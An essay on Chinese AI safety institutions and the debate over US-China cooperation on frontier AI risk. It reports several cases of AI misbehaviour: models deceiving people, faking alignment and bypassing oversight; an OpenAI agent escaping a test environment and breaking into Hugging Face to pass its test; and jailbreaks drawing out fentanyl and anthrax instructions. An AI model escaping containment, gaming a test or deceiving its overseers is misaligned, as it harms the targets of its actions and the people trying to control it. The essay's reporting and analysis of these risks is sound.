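# Chinese AI development and the international AI safety research community

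## The two research communities and how they came into contact

China is the second centre of advanced AI after the United States. Its companies release models that trail the best American ones by months, and its universities and laboratories study how such models could cause severe harm. Researchers in North America and Europe began studying these dangers earlier and set up their own institutions to do so. Over the past decade, members of the two communities have met at conferences, signed some of the same statements and sat on some of the same expert panels. People both inside and outside China disagree about how much further this contact should go.

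### What the researchers study

Frontier AI safety research is technical work on the severe harms that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause. Some of it concerns misuse, such as deliberately using a model to break into a network or develop a biological weapon. Most of the rest concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, which can happen without a malicious user. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) cite reports from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or bypassed the mechanisms meant to oversee them. They call the evidence for catastrophic risk inconclusive but growing. Researchers gather it largely through safety evaluations, which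 test whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, or how well its safeguards hold.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through an interface they control, so they can watch for abuse and cut off users. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards out of it. But outsiders can also examine it far more closely than a closed model. Most of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, so debates about openness are often about China.

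The Chinese word for what these researchers work on, *anquan* (安全), is hard to translate because it covers both "safety", which in English is mostly about accidents, and "security", which is mostly about adversaries. German uses *Sicherheit* in much the same way. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese terms for "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "national security", and officials also use it for public order. Translators often write "safety/security", as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does.

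China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, which according to Singer and colleagues deal mainly with politically sensitive content. The emphasis had changed little by 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the World AI Conference held in Shanghai each July, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators told him the working definition of safety was still security and control of information. Paul Triolo thought after the same conference that the meaning had begun to widen to include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. One indication of how far it had widened is a long report on AI safety by a major state-affiliated think tank, covered in *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The think tank acknowledged the risk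 of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the near-term likelihood low. A Chinese document, budget or institute with *anquan* in its title may therefore have nothing to do with frontier AI safety research.

### A field that grew up outside government, and one that did not

The Western community began with small non-profits and university institutes, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and private donors paid for much of the early work. Many of the donors and recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Companies that build frontier models later formed their own safety teams. Governments came last, with Britain and the United States announcing the first state AI safety institutes in November 2023. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had one. The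 British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests, for example, whether models could help a novice launch a cyberattack. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work alongside these government institutes.

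AI safety research was a small field for a long time. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with roots in effective altruism, estimates that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on technical safety research. It also estimates that around 100 people were working full-time on coordination between China and the West in 2021. Both figures are rough guesses, and the guide says the field is changing quickly.

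In China, AI safety research is done in universities, state-supported laboratories and standards bodies. Most of the organisations with authority over AI companies lack the skill to test a frontier model, which matters for anyone looking for a Chinese counterpart.

Ministries and regulators hold authority over AI in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has shaped the country's AI rules together with the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Companies that offer generative AI must undergo security assessments and file their algorithms. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turns broad policy into technical documents. It writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version was covered in September 2026 by Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. TC260 has also proposed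 eight standards for AI agents, programs that use software tools to act on a user's behalf. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of the newsletter, describes the committee's main worries as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the proposals also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which, according to the newsletter, suggests some concern about loss of control.

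The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government research institute that tests models and invites companies to register for rounds of assessment. Like other Chinese evaluators, it tests for a range of risks, from outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this testing hard to judge from outside.

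Shanghai AI Lab has the deepest technical skill. It trains the InternLM and InternVL families of large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that scores models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo argues that building models makes the lab better at testing them, because people who build frontier models have access to training checkpoints and internal activations, and learn how benchmarks become contaminated, in ways that outside testers cannot easily match. The lab also has a safety programme, AI45, whose work includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and robot safety.

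The Beijing groups start by asking which risks are worth testing for. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, roughly a municipal counterpart to a national AI safety institute. The institute's ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous agents and catastrophic and existential risks. At Tsinghua University, Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance works on evaluation standards and international cooperation. Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

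Concordia AI is harder to classify. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two of Concordia AI's leaders, describes it as an independent organisation based in Beijing. It publishes an annual report and a newsletter in English, runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks and hosts a safety forum at WAIC. English-language readers get much of what they know about Chinese safety work through Concordia AI, which is well informed and also an advocate. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the two leaders, said on the podcast that influential figures in 2023 had claimed China did not care about AI risk, and she presented the group's research as relevant to that claim.

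The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links many of these bodies and represents them abroad. In Triolo's account, the Chinese government is assembling a distributed network in which Shanghai builds the infrastructure for evaluation and Beijing develops concepts, governance and standards. China has handled semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in the same way, through overlapping institutions that combine research, industrial policy and standard-setting. Triolo now thinks foreign observers were asking the wrong question in the two years before the 2026 conference, when they kept asking where China's AI safety institute was.

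Triolo's map of the network is convincing, but he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to show it a model before release, or that the lab's findings affect regulatory approval. The lab also develops models and has commercial interests, so it would be judging its competitors. The network can do much of the technical work of a safety institute, but no part of it clearly has the independence or the power to act as a national evaluator.

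### The developers and their distance from the frontier

All these bodies would have to evaluate fairly few companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a paper that treats Chinese AI as a threat to American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The most often mentioned are Moonshot AI (Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), Tencent and MiniMax. Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei also train large models.

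How far Chinese models trail the American frontier depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models from different years on one index and looked up when a closed model first reached a given score. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337 and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. A closed American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi. Kimi did even better on a different index from the same testing company. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

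Government testers have found wider gaps. CAISI (2026) judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks alone at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

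Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after all of these government tests, so they cannot establish the size of the gap in December. A reasonable estimate is that publicly available Chinese models are about three months behind their American counterparts in general ability, and probably further behind in offensive cyber work. The gap to models that American companies keep in-house could be larger, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

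### From a talk to a signature

The first advocates of cooperation spoke up before there was any sign of this. 80,000 Hours published a guide to coordination between China and the West on catastrophic risks in 2018. A year later Brian Tse, then a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute and now the head of Concordia AI, gave a talk on the subject to an effective altruist audience. Tse said that China was far behind the United States in AI capabilities, and he based his case for cooperation on what would happen if that changed.

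Tse identified accidents, misuse and racing as risks that both sides had an interest in reducing. He proposed that researchers reduce accidents by attending the same safety workshops, testing their systems on the same benchmarks and writing technical standards through international bodies. He suggested limiting misuse through common norms on what laboratories publish, which was under debate that year because OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2. To slow a race, in which each developer drops precautions to stay ahead, he wanted laboratories to do safety research together across borders. As precedents, he cited a nuclear security centre in Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had jointly funded, and a forum for sharing information on computer security incidents that had ten American and eight Chinese members. Tse also named, but set aside, three complications that have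 since been the source of much of the opposition to cooperation: industrial espionage, the fusion of civil and military research, and civil liberties.

Singer and colleagues find that some Chinese technical experts were already concerned about catastrophic risk from AI by the late 2010s. They find that this concern entered policy in 2021, when an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng Yi, joined more than 100 others around the world in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn, senior Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint letter, the first product of a series of dialogues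 that still continues.

Those signatures came from individuals, but in November 2023 the Chinese government itself signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. Britain had invited China, over considerable objections, to a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most capable models. The declaration accepts that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It set no binding limits, but it mattered to the two research communities because Chinese scientists who talked about catastrophic risk could now cite a document that Beijing had endorsed. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024) presented the signature, together with China's joint statement with France on AI governance, as part of a wider turn towards diplomacy on the subject.

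Bletchley also led to a recurring international scientific report on AI safety, which Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, to lead. Zeng Yi advised on the first edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Bengio (2026) lists China among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of the second edition's advisory panel.

### How China came to have a safety institute of sorts

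The British and American institutes gave Chinese experts a model to copy. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents to reconstruct what followed. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The document listed this goal next to pandemics and cybersecurity without specifying which AI risks it covered, but some people took it as a signal.

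Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then hurriedly set up institutes, and websites appeared purportedly representing a Chinese national body. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with a slightly different name. There was no official word for months afterward.

CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. It brought together Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and others, so the government did not have to choose among these rivals. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks. CnAISDA's founding document included a call for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential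 risks, a subject absent from the French and Indian announcements.

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and that its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. They conclude that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed it mostly to have a seat in international discussions. Years of public statements support the first claim. The second is an inference about motive, though it fits well with a body that engages abroad and does no testing at home. CnAISDA has since gained some standing in China. In July 2025, it hosted the first WAIC plenary devoted to AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's conference.

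### Three positions

Observers draw different lessons from this history. Some argue that the two communities should work together because an engineered pathogen or an AI system that no one can control would cross borders. Tse has made this argument since 2019. Singer and colleagues put more hope in each country adopting the same technical ideas for its own reasons than in formal agreements.

Others favor keeping a distance. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that scientists on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks, but warns that the party's political aims constrain Chinese researchers and companies, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". *Red Lines*, written by national security specialists, treats the capability of Chinese models as the danger.

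Some people, most of them in China, reject a safety agenda led from the West. Fu Ying expressed a mild version of this view in her article announcing CnAISDA, where she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models. She granted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

Much of this disagreement is about things that somebody could check. If Chinese institutions do little research on severe harms, or if Chinese developers ignore that research when they release a model, there is little to cooperate with. If the research is substantial, cooperation depends on whether papers, joint projects and money can still cross borders, and whether a shared safety standard could work between countries that use the word "safety" so differently. It also depends on whether the US and Chinese governments would support it.

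## The case for working together

The argument for cooperation between Chinese and Western safety researchers rests on four premises, though few advocates set them out in order:

1. A serious accident or act of misuse in one country can harm the other.
2. Neither country can prevent such harm alone.
3. Researchers in both countries already study the same failures.
4. Some of what they learn makes AI systems safer without helping a rival much.

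If these hold, each country gains by sharing that knowledge, even with a competitor it does not trust.

Advocates in both countries describe the danger in similar terms. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the safety of AI systems, "wherever they are developed and deployed", concerns the United States. *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives AI-designed biological threats and automated cyberattacks as examples of risks "too significant for either nation to manage alone". A May 2026 essay from CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy institutes, goes further and argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead other countries towards effective rules, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously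 optimistic*.

Advocates of cooperation disagree about how much there should be. Some see a single research field that politics has divided, while others want a few limited exchanges between countries that will remain rivals.

### One field in two countries

Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and concluded that its AI safety researchers are "just like us". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers said they hoped to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. In their slides, they credited Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AISI with earlier work. Many of the Chinese papers he looked at had a close Western counterpart. He also heard that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American safety debates and write a daily report on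 them, but he could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. If this imbalance is typical, Americans may have more to learn from closer contact than the Chinese do.

The resemblance is stronger in the research than among the researchers. Labenz mostly met professors. When he asked one whether colleagues compared notes over lunch on how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, the professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that.

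Labenz devotes the episode to what he calls the "but China" objection. When someone proposes a new duty for American AI companies, someone else replies that China does not care about safety and will never slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) breaks the reasoning into steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it cannot slow down unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't.

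Labenz's main answer is that China has already slowed its own companies. He says the government kept companies from launching models comparable to ChatGPT for roughly six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. He adds that companies now talk to the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day. He concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and that Chinese companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish risk frameworks but did not.

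The 2023 delay is good evidence that Beijing can hold back its AI industry and sometimes will. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would do so to prevent loss of control, because the rules of that year dealt mainly with content. Labenz himself says that China has acted for "safety as they understand it". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restraint but neither wants to go first. But he doubts that superintelligence would give China the "decisive strategic advantage" that some American officials fear. If he is right, America would risk less by slowing down first than the objection assumes. Even if the objection is sound, much of the case for cooperation would still hold, because sharing a safety test or reporting an accident does not require anyone to slow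 down.

Labenz wants far more than shared tests. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* proposes a "Pax Robotica", in which both countries prosper from AI and neither uses it to threaten the other. He would trade American chips for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar power and robotics. He would also keep the two countries' AI technology similar enough for each to judge what the other can do, because he thinks uncertainty about the other's capabilities could lead to a cold war or a real one. As a first step, he wants Washington to make clear that its chip controls are not meant to obstruct safety collaborations, which he says the controls have discouraged. Anthropic, which sponsors the podcast, supports the controls he doubts. His account of Chinese attitudes comes largely from conversations with people he does not name, which readers cannot check, though they can check the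 papers and speeches he cites.

Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance and contributed to the WAIC report by Graylin and colleagues, also thinks the two countries share a problem but proposes a more limited response. She notes that Xi Jinping's speech at the conference distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which overlaps with the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. She argues that China and the United States, as the leading AI powers, have the most to lose from unsafe development. She calls for "selective coordination" on these risks instead of containment.

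### Limited exchanges between rivals

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is the main Chinese advocate of the narrower approach. China and the United States may struggle to become partners in AI, she wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), but they must not jointly contribute to systemic risk. By May she was calling sweeping frameworks possibly "unrealistic". In *Beyond the AI Race*, she proposed four things the two countries could do instead:

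- exchange technical methods for evaluating AI safety;
- run joint or parallel exercises on system failures and how each side might misread them;
- compare their terms and risk frameworks;
- explore ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them.

Much of the case for working together rests on the worry that an AI system can fail in a way that looks like an attack, and too quickly for a government to investigate before it responds. Two governments that already suspect each other may then treat an accident as an act of hostility. Graylin and colleagues report that participants at a WAIC session cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. The American and Soviet governments signed it when their navies were adversaries and expected to remain so.

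Xiao returned to the subject in September with *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), after the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue. She thought misuse by terrorists and criminals was the best place to start, and suggested voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides would consider unacceptable. For malfunctions of frontier systems, she proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. She also wanted designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could become more formal over time. Scientists would need safe places to meet, online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without making their next visa harder to get. She criticised Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing a clear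 agenda of its own.

Her list had grown by then to include deepfakes, fraud, children and jobs, but the proposal is still narrow because it would commit each government to little. Starting with terrorists and criminals also suits the Chinese audience. Graylin's contacts led him to think that proposals about loss of control would win little support in China, but that joint work against bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical domains might win some.

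Sheehan makes the American case for a similar approach, "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) assumes that each government will reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Contact between them can still make those decisions better informed. It can also ease the race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none. Sheehan thinks American officials need not take the other side at its word, because a long technical conversation shows whether it has thought seriously about a risk, even if not what it will do. That seems right for the participants, but these conversations would tell the Americans little about companies that send nobody.

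Some former American officials value the talks mainly for what Washington could learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) covers an event at which Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said it shows Americans where China is going and where it has failed. She also asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade people in Washington who see no other reason to talk, but it also gives any Chinese scientist who reads it a reason to say less.

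The broad and narrow versions conflict most directly over chips. Labenz would make them central to a deal. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials offered safety measures in return for looser export controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make anything safer. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would also exclude the controls from the talks and discuss only technical practice. Chinese participants may not accept that separation. Several people at WAIC told Graylin that if the US were serious about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, since developers who are short of it test less thoroughly.

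### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and datasets. Advocates of cooperation soon began citing the incident because the company had investigated it with the help of a Chinese model.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines, and none of the stolen credentials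 in the logs left the company's systems. With AI analysis, staff did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published this account on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Its models had escaped from a test environment and searched for information that would help them pass the test.

Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the incident discredits a zero-sum view of Chinese AI. He points out that if Washington had banned Chinese models, an American company under attack would have had only the American models that refused to help. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that the Chinese government's uses of AI threaten American security. Loke reaches a similar conclusion. Xiao wrote in September that the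 escaped agent was "ultimately contained with assistance" from the Chinese model.

Hugging Face's account does not support Xiao's wording. Staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. According to a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, also deciphered most of the agent's encrypted payloads. This presumably helped with the clean-up, but the company does not credit the model with stopping the attack.

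The model's Chinese origin also mattered less than Hugging Face's ability to run it on its own hardware without a provider's safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model from any other country could have done the job. Z.ai had published the weights, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone there took part in the investigation. Attackers can also run open-weight models without safeguards, and at first Hugging Face could not rule out that one had carried out the break-in. The company advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and said this was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. The incident is a strong argument against a blanket ban on Chinese models, but it offers little evidence about whether Chinese and American researchers should work together.

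The confusion over who was responsible is better evidence for cooperation, particularly for Xiao's emergency contacts. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Both companies were American and could contact each other. Schneier on Security suggests that the break-in would have been "an international crisis" if the model had come from a Chinese company. That is speculation, but the underlying failure is not limited to American models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models later found acting outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

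### Where the argument could fail

All four premises are empirical, and the evidence is strongest for the claim that harm can cross borders, since malware and pathogens can both spread between countries. But the common interest has limits. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that both governments want AI systems to do what their makers intend, yet neither is likely to give up using AI to find secret software flaws or recruit spies. They have reason to cooperate against accidents, criminals and terrorists, but much less reason to limit what their own agencies do.

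Chinese officials may find the claim that neither country can manage alone less convincing. Labenz came away thinking that they believe they could withdraw a dangerous open-weight model inside China by ordering cloud companies to stop running it. He thought they might even find illicit operators by their electricity use. No other government could do this, so a release that China thinks it can reverse would be permanent elsewhere. Labenz considers the officials' view a blind spot, since a pathogen made abroad with such a model could still reach China. Officials who don't share his concern have less reason to cooperate. Sheehan's case for working together depends least on the claim that neither country can manage alone, because he expects each to act for itself and asks only that it learn from the other.

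The case also requires real Chinese research on severe harms and developers willing to use it. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see American ones as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and expect to "piggyback on that work". That suggests they would use Western safety methods, but they can get many of them from published papers. Direct contact would add most on subjects that people do not publish about, such as sensitive tests and recent accidents.

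The hardest premise to establish is that researchers can share safety knowledge without helping a rival. The United States did this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that this worked because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. Training on human feedback, for example, made models both better behaved and more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that America should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but there is no agreed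 way to measure either number.

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of joint safety work: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor. They judged two areas comparatively safe, writing down shared procedures and research on verification. Shared procedures mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research includes ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, although inspectors might still learn about a data centre's hardware and security. They thought shared infrastructure and safety evaluations looked harder, but did not rule out either.

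That complicates the narrow version because evaluation comes first on Xiao's list, and Sheehan thinks methods of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could share. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may reveal what a government knows about pathogens, and Sheehan admits that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it. If the details prove too risky to share, he suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead. That would be safer, but it would teach much less to a laboratory that doesn't know how to run such a test.

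## The Western case for keeping a distance

Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that many people in Washington and Silicon Valley assume cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible. Most of the writers who argue for distance in detail are more selective. One wants dialogue but not Chinese leadership on standards. Another wants to weaken China's whole AI industry but leaves some room for narrow technical work. Only one comes close to rejecting cooperation outright.

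### Safety as control of information

In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, argued against a growing belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Others pointed to an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024.

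Colville compared the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator released three months later. Under the standards, developers should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, update the bank every month and guard against 31 risks. A Western tester would recognise some of the risks, but violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. A set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, so Colville considers the standards a fair guide to what the companies meant by "safety" in the pledge.

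Colville also asked three leading Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and described the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 named some.

A model can therefore pass a Chinese safety test partly because it withholds information. If a Western institute accepted that test as equivalent to its own, it would be vouching for censorship. Colville adds that some Western accounts of catastrophic AI risk include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. On those accounts, the Chinese standards require one of the harms that safety research is meant to prevent.

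This could happen through international standards, which World Trade Organisation rules require countries to use. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then used these rules to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. But they call such misuse the exception, and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

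In a later essay for the China Media Project, Colville answered an article in *Nature* urging governments to join WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body China was then proposing. Colville quotes an official commentary saying that China's new safety framework would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Both models gave instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, while OpenAI closed the project's accounts after one such prompt. The tests were too few and too informal to rank the world's models, but they fit Colville's view that China's many AI rules had left a basic safety problem unsolved.

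Colville still calls international cooperation "a must", but objects to letting China lead it and to agreements that use the word "safety" without defining it.

The best reply is to accept Colville's evidence and narrow the cooperation. Graylin describes a WAIC session at which participants borrowed from private international law the idea that countries with different laws can deal with each other without a common rulebook if they agree on terms and procedures. For AI, that would mean a shared set of tests and common categories for incidents, while each government kept its own rules on content. Evaluators can test whether a model can help make a pathogen without taking a position on Taiwan. This answers the objection as long as the two sides recognise the results of particular tests and never jointly certify a model as "safe".

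A more optimistic reply is that the Chinese meaning of the word is changing. According to Triolo's part of the same report, a leading AI safety researcher joked after Xi's speech at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". But the regulators' working definition, as Graylin heard it, was still the old one, so basing a shared standard on the speech would be risky.

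### Chinese models as the threat

In *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler argues that the greatest risks of Chinese AI come from the political system behind it. His objection would remain even if both countries agreed on what safety means. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so he treats any Chinese company as a possible instrument of the state.

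Remler sorts the risks by how they arise. The party-state can use AI models directly, for example in military planning, surveillance or covert influence campaigns. It can also benefit when the models spread abroad, because foreign companies and governments come to depend on them. Hostile states and criminals can download the models. Running a model on one's own servers stops data from flowing to China, but Remler argues that the model's political slant and security flaws remain.

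He then assesses models from seven leading Chinese developers, drawing mostly on tests by other people. Some of the most striking results compare DeepSeek's models with American models or human experts:

| Area | DeepSeek result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber requests | R1 refused less than half as often | GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Virology questions, text only | R1 scored 38.6% | Human average of 22.6% |
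| Party talking points in Chinese-language answers | 9.3% for R1, 25.7% for its update four months later | 1.4% to 3.6% for OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Hijacked agents | 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Agents built on American models |

These models date from 2025, and DeepSeek has since replaced them. Remler's evidence on biology covers more companies. When Tencent and ByteDance moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Tencent's refusal rate on one set of harmful biology questions fell from 98 to 6 percent and ByteDance's fell from 96 to 7 percent. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks revealed the drop. Remler infers that developers patch safeguards in response to published scores rather than building them in from the start. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much such models raise the risk of a biological attack.

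Remler judged that Chinese models could help with individual stages of a cyberattack but still needed human guidance for complex ones. He thought they might pass this limit in 2026. The later British and American test of Kimi K3 largely supports his assessment, since the model completed the whole simulated attack once.

Remler concludes that Washington should judge Chinese models more by what they can do than by how far behind they are. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself endangers the target even if America has a better model. Most of his six recommendations are ways to learn more. They include a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, classified testing at the national laboratories and monthly meetings with a core group of allies. He also wants harsher measures, such as tighter export controls, and thinks the most effective policies are those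 that reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI.

He says little about cooperation itself. He calls its advocates "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, but he leaves open whether they have a point on "narrow technical questions". His argument therefore counts against anything that strengthens Chinese AI in general, but not clearly against telling a Chinese laboratory that its safeguards have failed.

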